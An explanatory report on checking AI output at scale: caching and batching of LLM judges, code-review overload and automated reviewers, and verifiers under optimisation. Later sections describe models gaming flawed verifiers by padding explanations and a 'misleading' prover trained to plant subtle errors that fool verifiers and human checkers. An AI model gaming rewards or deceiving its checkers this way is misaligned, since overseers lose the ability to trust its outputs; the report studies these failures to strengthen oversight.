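Batching saves money mainly because many items share one copy of the instructions. Caching can provide much of the same saving while keeping each item in its own prompt. A language model's internal results for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if every prompt begins with exactly the same instructions, a provider can store the results for that part, called the prefix, and reuse them in later calls. The model then has to process only the new item.

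Let *S* be the number of tokens in the shared instructions, *L* the number in each item, *k* the number of items in a batch, and *c* the price of a cached token as a fraction of the normal price. The table follows Xie and Alanwar's formulas, with an example where *S* = 2,000, *L* = 200, *k* = 25 and *c* = 0.1. It leaves out output costs and the one-time cost of storing the prefix.

| Method | Input cost per item | Example, in full-price tokens |
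|---|---|---|
| One item per call, no cache | *S* + *L* | 2,200 |
| One item per call, cached prefix | *cS* + *L* | 400 |
| Batch, no cache | *S*/*k* + *L* | 280 |
| Batch, cached prefix | *cS*/*k* + *L* | 208 |

In this example, caching cuts the cost of separate calls by 82%. Cached separate calls still cost more than a batch of 25, but they would cost the same as an uncached batch of ten, where *c* equals 1/*k*, and less than a smaller uncached batch, where *c* is below 1/*k*.

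To get this saving, all the shared text has to come before the item, but many prompts put the question after it. Anthropic and OpenAI charge a tenth of the normal price or less for cached tokens on their current models, but only for prefixes above a minimum length of 512 to 4,096 tokens, depending on the model, so short instructions may not qualify. Teams that run their own models can reuse prefixes of any length at almost no cost. A model that reasons before each verdict may also write more in 25 separate calls than in one, and caching doesn't reduce the cost of output.

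The same method works for checking one long output against many rubrics, with the output as the shared prefix and the rubric at the end. For an average RuVerBench coding run, five separate checks would cost as much as about 69,000 full-price tokens if *c* is 0.1. The same checks would cost 247,000 without caching, and one batched call would cost 49,000. The extra 20,000 tokens seem worth paying for if the judge loses 20 or 30 points of accuracy when given five rubrics in one call.

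Teams that control the model itself can also put many items in one prompt and block the model's attention between them, so that each verdict depends only on the instructions and its own item. Each item's label and position number must also stay the same wherever the item appears in the prompt. Unlike voting, either method prevents the other items from affecting a verdict by design, except through rounding.

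### What is known about frontier models

Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, tested 16 models on simple tasks such as counting the positive reviews in a list. They used only items that every model had judged correctly when given one at a time, and put between 2 and 2,000 of them in each prompt. Success usually fell slightly between about 20 and 100 items and noticeably above 200. At 2,000 items, every model gave the right total less than 20% of the time. Averaged over all tasks and list lengths, GPT-5 succeeded 81.8% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 80.3%, Grok 4 70.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 60.3%.

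This collapse looks worse than it would for a verifier that returns a verdict on each item, because a single mistake usually makes a total wrong. A model that judged each review correctly 99.9% of the time would get all 2,000 right in only 14% of attempts (0.999^2000). Chen and colleagues also limited each response to 20,000 tokens, or ten per item in the longest lists, so some of the failures may come from a lack of room to work through the items.

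In these tests, the number of items had a stronger effect than the length of the text. Pipal and colleagues used a padded prompt and found a similar result for the number of questions about each tweet, but they didn't make that comparison for the number of tweets. Chen and colleagues also found that shuffling the items had little effect on the success rate. Like stable accuracy, this doesn't show that individual verdicts stay the same.

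None of the models in Xie and Alanwar's main experiments was a frontier model, and their results don't show a clear trend with size. On harm, the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma-4 changed 8.4% of its decisions between batches, compared with 13.0% for the small version. Qwen3-32B changed 14.6%, almost as many as Qwen3-8B at 15.5%. Xie and Alanwar tested a closed moderation model, Jev 1.13, in an earlier study of Chinese comments. Grading 16 comments per request instead of one changed 9.2% and 10.7% of its decisions on two datasets, while repeating the same batches changed less than 2%. They haven't released the data from that study, so others can't easily check the results.

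A team can test its own verifier without labelled data. It can grade a few hundred typical items alone and in two different random batches, count how many decisions change, and compare that with how many change when it only renames the items. If the two counts are about equal, the other items in a batch have little effect, and batching is probably safe for the items tested. If changing the batch alters many more decisions than renaming does, the team can still batch the clear items, but borderline ones need to be graded individually.

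## What happens when output grows faster than the capacity to check it?

At the companies that have measured this, people checked a smaller share of the output and automated reviewers took over much of the checking. Failures that are easy to count, such as changes that had to be undone, didn't become more common, but those counts miss many errors. The best evidence comes from code review, in which a developer submits a change as a pull request and colleagues read it before it joins the main code. Each check may be as accurate as before, but nobody has time to check everything carefully, which is a different problem from putting many items in one model call.

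### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and it did not limit spending on AI tools. By April 2026 the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. AI may not explain all of the increase. The study compared developers with their colleagues in the same month and attributed a factor of about 1.46 to AI use.

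The number of people reviewing code grew much more slowly than the number of pull requests.

| | Before the increase | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

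The total number of pull requests tripled and the share that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so the number of unreviewed pull requests grew roughly ninefold. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment. An approval without comment doesn't rule out a careful reading, but reading each pull request as carefully as before would have taken even more time because the median one had also grown from 35 to 61 lines.

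Thorough review stayed slow. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of pull requests with written human comments took at least 63 hours from first commit to merging. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because more changes skipped thorough review.

Other organisations show a weaker version of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use, and the review rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with traceable AI use. The gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by a person with AI help in open-source projects closed without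 explicit review.

### What flat merge and revert rates can show

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, called reverts, fell slightly. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%. They describe this as essentially flat, but the share of pull requests that failed to merge rose from 9% to 15%.

The merge rate is weak evidence either way, because it depends on how strict the reviewers are. If they approve more without reading closely, worse code can merge at the same rate. Reverts are more informative because they happen after merging, but they only count errors that someone noticed:

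revert rate = share of changes with a serious error × chance that someone notices and reverts it

The revert rate would stay the same if the share of bad changes doubled and the chance of noticing them halved, which could realistically happen when fewer people read the code. Customers are also affected by the number of reverted changes, which grows with output even when the rate is flat. A company that reverts 1% of its changes reverts 10 when it makes 1,000 changes and 31 when it makes 3,100.

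He et al. estimate that AI use at the April 2026 level multiplied a developer's bug-fix pull requests by 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. After merging an AI-written change, developers were more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week, but they were also more likely to open a new feature, by nearly the same amount, which suggests they were busier rather than cleaning up after the AI. The test didn't check whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change, so it could easily miss a moderate increase in defects.

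The flat rates are therefore good evidence against a large rise in obvious, quickly discovered failures, but they provide little evidence about security holes, rare bugs or code that will be hard to maintain.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

If people can't read everything, the automated reviewer's accuracy matters more. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding system. By October 2025, the reviewer was checking every pull request inside OpenAI and more than 100,000 a day from outside the company.

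OpenAI trained the same model to write code and, as a separate task, to review it, first with GPT-5-Codex and later with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), the training focused on finding critical flaws, and the model explores the codebase and runs code and tests during a review. Experienced engineers then graded its comments on recent changes to open-source projects for correctness and importance. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) adds that training has to work whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Trębacz and colleagues don't give the reward formula or the amount of training data.

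#### Why it favours precision

OpenAI deliberately accepted somewhat lower error recall in return for fewer false alarms. The team wants a comment to have a high value of

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

A comment is worth posting when this is above zero, which means that

P(correct) > (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

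Suppose a developer needs 10 minutes to check a comment and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment about a bug that would take an hour to fix later is worth posting if it has at least a 37.5% chance of being right. If the bug would take only 15 minutes, the comment needs an 86% chance. A typo that would take 5 minutes is never worth mentioning. For a failure that would take 1,000 minutes, a 3% chance is enough.

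The formula alone therefore doesn't favour precision for the worst bugs. OpenAI's stronger argument is that developers ignore or switch off a noisy reviewer. If a reviewer finds 80% of bugs but developers read only 40% of its comments, they learn about 32% of the bugs. If it finds 50% and they read 90% of its comments, they learn about 45%.

When training code generators, OpenAI instead wants automated checks to catch as many errors as possible, and it tolerates more false alarms because no developer has to read them. Those checks can also use extra information about what the task requires, whereas a deployed reviewer often has to infer what the author intended.

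#### The whole repository or only the change

Most earlier automated reviewers read only the diff, the lines that a change adds or removes. That is fast, but some errors aren't visible there. If a change makes a function return prices in cents instead of dollars, the diff can look correct while another file still expects dollars.

With only the diff and a default prompt, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. Giving it the repository and letting it run code improved both error recall and precision, and training it for review improved the results further. Access to both helps because the reviewer can check a possible bug by reading other files or running a test before commenting.

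#### More computation, and AI-written code

Trębacz and colleagues also varied how much computation the reviewer could use, testing it on problems that an earlier version had found and people had confirmed. The reviewer still found a large share of the serious problems when it used only a small fraction as many tokens as the generator. More computation mostly reduced false alarms.

This is some evidence that checking code can take less compute than writing it. But the test includes only bugs that the earlier reviewer caught. If successive versions of the reviewer miss the same kinds of bugs, measured recall will be too high at every budget.

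The reviewer found a smaller share of the known problems in Codex-written code than in human-written code, and its recall fell faster on Codex's code as the budget shrank. In ordinary use, it commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex's cloud agent. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. OpenAI concludes that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both kinds of code.

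That seems a little generous, since both comparisons favour human-written code. The gap could arise because a model misses the kinds of mistakes it makes itself, much as most of the stronger audio critics judged their own reasoning less accurately than that of others. But the two sets of known problems may also differ in difficulty, and people may care less about polishing a change that an agent wrote for them.

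### Why 52.7% doesn't measure missed bugs

Overall, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is a rough measure of precision, because its denominator is the number of comments. It doesn't account for bugs that the reviewer never mentioned.

Suppose a codebase has 100 bugs. One reviewer posts 19 comments, and 10 of them lead to a bug fix. Another posts 152 comments, and 80 of them lead to a bug fix. Both have an acceptance rate of 52.6%, but the first misses 90 bugs and the second misses 20.

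The figure isn't an exact measure of precision either, because an author may dismiss a correct suggestion, or follow a mistaken one because Codex can make the edit in seconds. Trębacz describes comments on her own code that she first thought were wrong and accepted only after an hour of investigation. OpenAI also reports that fewer merged changes needed later bug fixes. That would be better evidence about missed bugs, but OpenAI gives no numbers.

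### Testing reviewers on bugs that people found

To measure error recall, researchers need a list of bugs that doesn't come from the reviewer being tested. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built one called CRBugBench from project histories. It has 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source repositories, each with a known bug. Human reviewers caught half of the bugs before merging, and the rest were found later and traced by the team to the changes that introduced them. The agent receives the repository as it was at the time and isn't told that there is a bug.

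The table shows how often the known bug appeared among an agent's five highest-ranked comments.

| Model | Bugs human reviewers caught | Bugs that escaped human review | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | $2.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | $1.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | $1.22 |

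The best score, averaged over both halves, rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to 71.9% with Opus 5 in July. Every model did worse on bugs that had escaped human review, so some of the same bugs seem hard for both people and AI reviewers to catch.

These scores still don't measure the share of all bugs found, because nobody knows how many remain undiscovered. They also don't measure false alarms. Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per pull request, and at most a few could match the one known bug. The others might be real problems or false alarms.

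Recall was up to 25.5% lower on 800 further pull requests from two large private repositories. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46% in the open-source set, and this difference explains about a fifth of the gap. Bugs were also harder to find in larger changes. The odds of finding one were 0.59 times as high when the change was one standard deviation larger (on a logarithmic scale), which would lower a 72% chance to about 60%. Since AI-written changes tend to be larger, automated reviewers may become less accurate when people have less time to check the reviewers' work.

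More reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Luna's recall from 36% to 57%, but at 23 times the cost. The best value came from a prompt that told agents to explore more, report more findings and rank them by severity, which improved results by up to 5.8% for about 10% more money. Ranking can avoid part of OpenAI's trade-off. When agents found the known bug, they ranked it among their first three comments 89% of the time, so a reviewer can search widely and show developers only the top of the list.

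Yang and colleagues calculate that people and Claude Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. That figure assumes that people still catch every bug they caught in the past and the agent catches 64.2% of the rest. The assumption about people may not hold once reviewers are overloaded or trust the agent. If people caught only half of the bugs they used to, and the agent caught 79.6% of the ones they newly missed, the total would be about 77%. With no human review, it would be 71.9%.

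### Meta's automatic approval of low-risk changes

Another response is to stop asking people to check changes that look safe. At Meta, the number of code changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, and the average change that a person merged roughly doubled in length. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe RADAR, a system that approves some changes without human review. A typical change written by an AI agent has to pass three stages:

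1. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code and agents without a good record. For one large group of automated tasks, a task qualifies only if its changes caused no production incidents in the past 60 days.
2. The Diff Risk Score, which Meta (2025) built by fine-tuning a Llama language model, estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. Tasks with a good record can use RADAR for the safest 50% of changes, and most others only for the safest 20%.
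3. A language model reads the change. It must classify every part as safe, such as removing unused code or adding a test, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

If a change passes, it merges after a delay in which a person can still reject it; otherwise it goes to a human reviewer. Changes written by people face stricter limits, and by default only the safest 5% can merge this way.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, at a rate of up to 25,000 reviews a day. Its changes had a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the incident rate. Meta doesn't publish the underlying rates. (The paper also reports that the median time to close fell by "over 330%", which is impossible for a duration. It may mean that changes reviewed by people took more than four times as long.)

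RADAR gets the easy changes, so its low incident rate doesn't show that it reviews better than people do. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the 10% of changes that a risk score ranks as riskiest contain 60% of those that cause incidents. That tenth has 6 times the average incident rate (0.6 / 0.1), and the rest have 0.44 times the average (0.4 / 0.9). The riskiest tenth therefore has 13.5 times the incident rate of the rest, even if every change gets the same review. RADAR adds several more filters, so selection could plausibly explain most of the fiftyfold difference. As RADAR's selection improves, the changes in the comparison group also become riskier on average, because the hard ones stay with people.

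The denominator may exaggerate the difference further. Meta calculates the rates over all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including those it didn't merge. If nobody merged those later, the incident rate per merged change would be 1.6 times as high, or about a thirtieth of the comparison rate.

Experts at Meta examined each incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. That is the right question to ask, but the answer relies on the company's own judgment in hindsight. A more reliable test would randomly assign half of the changes that qualify for RADAR to human reviewers.

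### Where to spend a fixed checking budget

Suppose a team has 1,000 changes and 100 hours of human review. Twenty changes would cause an incident, and 12 of those are among the 100 that a risk score ranks highest, as in Meta's example. Assume that each 20 minutes of reading halves the chance that a reviewer misses the fault:

chance of catching a fault after *t* minutes = 1 − 0.5^(*t*/20)

Spreading the budget evenly gives reviewers 6 minutes per change and a 19% chance of catching each fault. Concentrating it on the riskiest tenth of changes gives them an hour per change and an 87.5% chance of catching each fault in those changes. The last row adds an automated reviewer that catches half of the faults across all changes, and assumes that the faults it misses are no harder for people to catch than the others.

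| Use of the 100 hours | Caught in riskiest 100 (12 faults) | Caught in other 900 (8 faults) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly, 6 minutes each | 2.3 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| Riskiest tenth, 60 minutes each | 10.5 | 0 | 10.5 |
| Riskiest tenth, plus automated review of everything | 11.3 | 4.0 | 15.3 |

Concentrating the team's time on the riskiest tenth catches nearly three times as many faults as spreading it evenly. It is better as long as that tenth contains more than about 21% of the faults (0.188 / 0.875). If the risk score were useless, the riskiest tenth would contain only two of the 20 faults and the team would catch 1.8, fewer than by spreading its time evenly.

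The result also depends on how quickly reviewers find faults. If 6 minutes were enough to catch 70% of faults and an hour caught 90%, spreading the time evenly would catch 14 faults, while concentrating it would catch only 10.8. Checks that work quickly should therefore cover everything, which supports using automated review on every change and saving human time for the risky ones. The last row is optimistic because it ignores time spent on false alarms, and because CRBugBench suggests that the bugs an automated reviewer misses are often hard for people to find too.

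*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, describes a randomised trial at Meta that concentrated extra review on the riskiest changes. Meta took 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5% and assigned an extra reviewer to about half. Change authors in that half also saw a warning if they tried to merge without approval from that reviewer or another recommended one. Compared with the other half, these changes received 6% more comments, 13% more were abandoned, and 9.56% more ended with a risk score below the threshold. They took only 0.45% longer to process.

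Random assignment makes it likely that the new procedure caused these differences, but Paraspatki and colleagues didn't report whether it prevented incidents. A lower score shows only that the model that flagged the change now rates it as safer. Active reading time rose by 1%, so the trial tested a much smaller shift in attention than the one in the example.

A team that stops reading low-risk changes also finds it harder to notice when its risk score is wrong. If it spent 10 of its 100 hours on random checks of the other 900 changes, at an hour each, it would check ten of them, and there would be a more than 90% chance that none of the ten had a fault. The team would have to rely mostly on incident records, which show a mistake only after it has caused harm.

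## Do verifiers hold up when the generator is optimised against them?

Verifiers often become less reliable under optimisation, because using a verifier to select outputs or train a generator favours whatever the verifier accepts, including outputs it accepts by mistake. A verifier can therefore do well on a benchmark of ordinary outputs and badly on outputs from a generator trained against it. In some experiments, the true quality of the generator's outputs fell while their scores rose, and in others researchers found no measurable harm.

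### How optimisation finds a verifier's mistakes

Suppose a generator answers 10% of hard questions correctly, and the verifier accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 95 of the 100 correct ones and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so 68% of the accepted answers are correct. If optimisation raises the false acceptance rate to 20%, the verifier accepts 180 wrong answers, and only 35% of the accepted answers are correct. Balanced accuracy, however, drops only from 95% to 87.5%.

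False acceptance can rise even if the verifier stays the same. Suppose it accepts 80% of wrong answers that have one particular flaw and 3% of all other wrong answers. If 2.6% of wrong answers have the flaw, false acceptance is 5% overall. If training the generator raises that share to 22%, false acceptance rises to 20%. A benchmark built from the untrained generator's answers would contain so few examples of the flaw that the weakness would barely affect the verifier's score.

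Training usually improves the generator as well. If the same training raised the share of correct answers from 10% to 30%, 67% of accepted answers would be correct, about the same as at the start. A team that tracked only this figure wouldn't notice that its verifier had become four times as likely to accept a wrong answer.

Using a verifier to choose among many answers can exploit its mistakes even when the generator isn't trained against it, especially on questions the generator can't answer. If each wrong answer has a 5% chance of passing and the verifier's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 wrong answers passes is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. Cobbe and colleagues blamed this kind of search when extra samples made their system less accurate.

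### Training against flawed verifiers

An output's true quality is usually unknown, so it is hard to measure how far a verifier's score has drifted from it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task where a program can compute the true quality. A set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the agent's role and the tool it is trying to use. A model with 4 billion parameters explains each decision by citing the features responsible. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so the program can find every minimal set of features that settles a decision. It then scores the explanation with an F1 that combines the precision and recall of its citations.

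The team trained the model against several deliberately flawed verifiers. The exact verifier also scored every output, but the team didn't use those scores in training. Before this training, the model's exact score on rules it hadn't seen was 0.73. The table shows the scores after 150 training steps, with two numbers where the team ran the training twice.

| Verifier used for the reward | Its own score, in training | Exact score, on unseen rules |
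|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93, 0.89 | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Uses rules with one rule missing | 0.62, 0.46 | 0.88, 0.84 |
| LLM judge | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.52, 0.35 | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Checks only the allow-or-block decision | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Checks only recall | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Checks only whether the cited features suffice | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.67, 0.64 |

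The last verifier rewards an explanation if the cited features are enough to settle the decision. Adding features can never make a sufficient set insufficient, so the model learned to pad its explanations. In one run the average number of features cited rose from 5.1 to 8.6 out of ten, and one late explanation cited eight features when three were enough. The recall-only verifier doesn't penalise extra features either, and the model padded its explanations there too.

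Checking only the decision did harm for another reason. The model soon got every decision right, so all its outputs earned full reward. The training method compares rewards within a group of outputs, as GRPO does, so equal rewards left the model with nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps.

The verifier with a missing rule gave scores that were much too low, but it still ranked explanations almost correctly, and the model did about as well as with the exact verifier. The model also improved when the verifier randomly misread each feature with a probability of 5%, which causes at least one error in 40% of explanations (1 − 0.95^10). At 15% per feature, which affects 80% of explanations, the model ended up worse than it started.

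Arunkumar and colleagues also tested the verifiers on prepared explanations without any model in training. They measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations, counting ties as half. The rate was 50% for the verifier that checked only the decision, the same as guessing, and 21% for the one that checked whether the cited features sufficed. A similar test on the training rules helped to explain the later damage, meaning the exact score lost compared with training on the exact verifier:

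damage ≈ β × *s* × *u*

Here *s* is the rate of wrong preferences and *u* is the share of training steps in which the group's rewards differed. The factor β was 1.81 for verifiers that scored explanations too high on average and 0.77 for those that scored them too low. This is plausibly because inflated scores often reward a bad habit the model can learn, while scores that are too low mostly waste good examples.

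The direction of these results seems more dependable than their size. When the team repeated the experiment with different software and hardware and a second model family, the sufficiency verifier lowered scores in all ten runs, though in three of them the drop was within two standard errors of zero. The drops ranged from 0.02 to 0.10 points, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiment, and the team couldn't find out why they were smaller.

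The LLM judge's good result comes from a single run. Like the fixed rule it replaced, the judge only had to identify which features an explanation cited. An LLM judge that has to decide whether a proof or report is correct can go wrong in many more ways.

Padding can also escape notice after training. When tested on real access policies it hadn't seen before, the model trained on the sufficiency verifier still cited nearly everything, with a recall of 96.5% and a precision of 70.2%. Its precision tied for the lowest of any version tested, but its F1 was the highest because citing nearly everything happens to score well on those policies.

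### Prover-verifier games

Developers can train a better verifier on the mistakes that optimisation exposes. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics. They trained a small verifier alongside two generators, which they call provers. The helpful generator earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the misleading one for wrong solutions that it accepts. Both generators are the same large model with different prompts.

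The team also wanted solutions that people could check. When they trained the generator only to reach correct final answers, its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, judged these more slowly and less accurately than the original model's solutions.

Each round of the game has two phases:

1. The verifier starts from its initial state and learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones. In the first round the solutions come from the original generator. In later rounds the team adds solutions from the helpful and misleading generators of all earlier rounds.
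2. The generator also starts from its initial state and trains against the new verifier. Its prompt assigns it the helpful or the misleading role at random.

A program compares final answers with an answer key to determine which solutions are correct. The reward then depends on how far the verifier's score is above or below the average for other solutions to the same problem in the same role. For example:

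| Role | Solution | Verifier's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Correct | 0.8 above average | +0.8 |
| Helpful | Wrong | 0.8 above average | −0.8 |
| Misleading | Wrong | 0.8 above average | +0.8 |
| Misleading | Correct | 0.8 above average | −0.8 |
| Either | Either | Below average | −1 |

The fixed penalty in the last row of the table makes the generator learn to be convincing first. Another version of the reward, which put correctness first (or incorrectness, for the misleading role), worked less well. With that version, the two roles remained easy to tell apart by style, and the team suspects that the verifier learned to recognise the role instead of the mistake. With the reward in the table, a very small classifier could distinguish the roles almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but hardly better than chance in the last.

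#### Did the verifier become harder to fool?

To test each round's verifier, Kirchner and colleagues trained new misleading generators against it and counted the steps until they succeeded. For two of the three attacks, success meant that 95% of the generator's solutions were wrong and that the wrong ones scored as high on average as the helpful generator's correct ones. The third attack rewarded the generator only for a high score and succeeded when the generator's accuracy fell below 20%.

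The attacks generally needed more steps in later rounds. Two could still fool a verifier with a thousandth of the generator's pretraining compute until the last of the five rounds. After the first round, none fooled a verifier with a hundredth of that compute within 8,000 steps. The verifiers became more robust, but a longer or different kind of attack might still succeed, and the team describes its tests as far from complete.

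The relative size of the two models mattered. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the generator's compute was too weak, and training became unstable. A verifier as large as the generator didn't become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a generator can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model, although they can't rule out that badly chosen training settings caused the result. If they are right, using the same model as generator and verifier is a poor choice for this kind of training.

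#### Effects on human checkers

In the main human study, 75 contractors had up to 45 seconds to judge each solution. They became faster and more accurate on the helpful generator's solutions over the rounds. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and much more often correct. They were still correct less often than solutions from the generator trained only for correct answers, a gap the team calls a "legibility tax".

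The misleading generator's mistakes became subtler. In one late example, two people split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and each gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. They need 3 gallons, because 1,150 / 400 is 2.875. The generator's solution is orderly and correct except that it gives the result of this division as 3.25, which rounds up to 4 gallons and makes each person's share $100 instead of $75.

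Contractors were worse at judging the misleading solutions from later rounds, so the game also seems to produce a generator that is better at fooling people. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a pilot study with ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or practice could also have changed their accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the misleading generator to supply subtle errors for training critics. This would automate the work of the contractors who planted bugs for CriticGPT.

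Some judges have also accepted answers with no content. One of the high-scoring wrong solutions from an early round of the game contained no real working. A person can easily spot such failures, but a team that tracks only the verifier's score may miss them.

### Adversarial training since 2024

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) applied a similar idea to single steps. A generator rewrites a correct step from a mathematical solution, and a process reward model decides whether the new step is correct. Both are versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The generator's reward is 1 if the new step is wrong and the reward model accepts it, 0 if the reward model catches the error, and −1 if the step is still correct. The reward model gets 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

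The two models take turns, with five updates each. Half of the steps used to train the reward model are correct steps from the original solutions, and the rest come from current and earlier versions of the generator. Including steps from earlier versions helps prevent the reward model from forgetting errors it had learned to catch.

Juneja and colleagues measured the benefit by letting the reward model guide a separate solver as it chose its next steps. The table shows the solver's accuracy with GPT-OSS-120B for their method and for ReST-MCTS, which creates training data for a reward model by searching through possible solutions.

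| Problems | Guided by ReST-MCTS | Guided by adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| JEEBench | 69.1% | 70.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 84.3% | 89.4% |
| AIME25 | 91.0% | 94.5% |
| AMC | 67.4% | 70.7% |

The reward model was trained on MATH problems, and its advantage appears only on the other four sets. That fits the claim that harder, more varied errors help it generalise. But the paper's headline gain of 3.4 percentage points is hard to reproduce from its own results. For the Gemma-3-27B solver, the reported averages differ by 12.6 points, although the largest gain on any single set is 6.4. Weighting the five sets equally gives average gains of 1.8 to 2.9 points for the four solvers.

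Solver accuracy also measures error recall only indirectly, because a better solver needs less help from the verifier and a weaker one may fail even when the verifier catches its errors. A more direct test would give the reward model the same wrong steps before and after adversarial training, then train a new generator to attack both versions.

The labels are another weak point in this method. A fixed program decides whether a rewritten step is wrong by comparing its wording, numbers and order of operations with a reference solution. If the program mistakes an unusual but correct step for an error, the generator gets a reward for writing it and the reward model learns to reject it. Both models could then gradually learn the program's mistakes.

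*V1* (2026) describes a different risk, which arises when a single model is trained as both generator and verifier. The model can start producing empty or trivially wrong solutions because they are easy to judge. Its correct verdicts then earn high reward while its solutions get worse. This can happen if the verifier trains on pairs in which both solutions are wrong. High verifier accuracy in such a system may only mean that the solutions have become easier to judge.

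*Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines a fixed check with a verifier that keeps learning as the generator changes. The fixed check rewards correct answers but does little to constrain other qualities, such as style. The verifier, a second model called the discriminator, learns to tell the generator's outputs from human examples. This could help against new flaws in the outputs, though an output can resemble human work and still be wrong.

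### An audit that found no hacking

A generator optimised against a verifier doesn't always find a mistake worth exploiting. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to refute false mathematical claims, which they made by removing one condition from true theorems. For example, every prime number greater than 2 is odd, but without "greater than 2" the claim is false and 2 is a counterexample. A short program for each claim checks that the proposed counterexample meets the remaining conditions and breaks the conclusion.

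Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote these programs, so they could contain errors. One of the researchers checked 177 of the programs' verdicts by hand:

| Program's verdict | Researcher agreed | Researcher disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 99 | 2 |
| Rejected | 74 | 2 |

The team found no sign that the model had learned to exploit the programs. One of the two wrongly accepted answers didn't violate the conclusion, and the other described an invalid mathematical object. In one of the disputed rejections, the claim was still true without one of its conditions, so the model had been right to give no counterexample.

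The paper reports a false-accept rate of 2.0%, but this is the share of accepted answers that were wrong (2 of 101). The programs accepted 2 of the 76 answers that the researcher considered wrong, or 2.6%. That is low for outputs of a model trained with such programs, but the sample is small, and the true share of accepted answers that are wrong could plausibly be as high as 7%.

The test is also easier than it might seem. All 177 answers were to problems kept out of training, so the model had never earned a reward from the particular programs that judged them. The audit would probably have caught a common trick that works on many programs, but a trick that works on only one training problem's program wouldn't appear. Also, 31 of the answers came from the model before it had any reinforcement learning.

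Even when a verifier's verdicts are accurate, a model can learn a bad habit if developers turn them into the wrong reward. Zouak and colleagues compared a reward for complete success with one that also gave partial credit for meeting some of the conditions. Under the partial-credit reward, even a failed counterexample earned at least 0.10 if the program could read it, while giving no counterexample brought a penalty of 0.20. Both versions of the model refuted about half of the false claims, but the one trained with partial credit had learned to offer a counterexample even when none existed. When shown true theorems in the same format, it recognised only 33% as true, compared with 66% for the other version, averaged over four training runs.

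### When the specification is too weak

A proof checker compares a program with a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do. If the specification leaves out part of what people wanted, the checker can accept a useless program without making an error.

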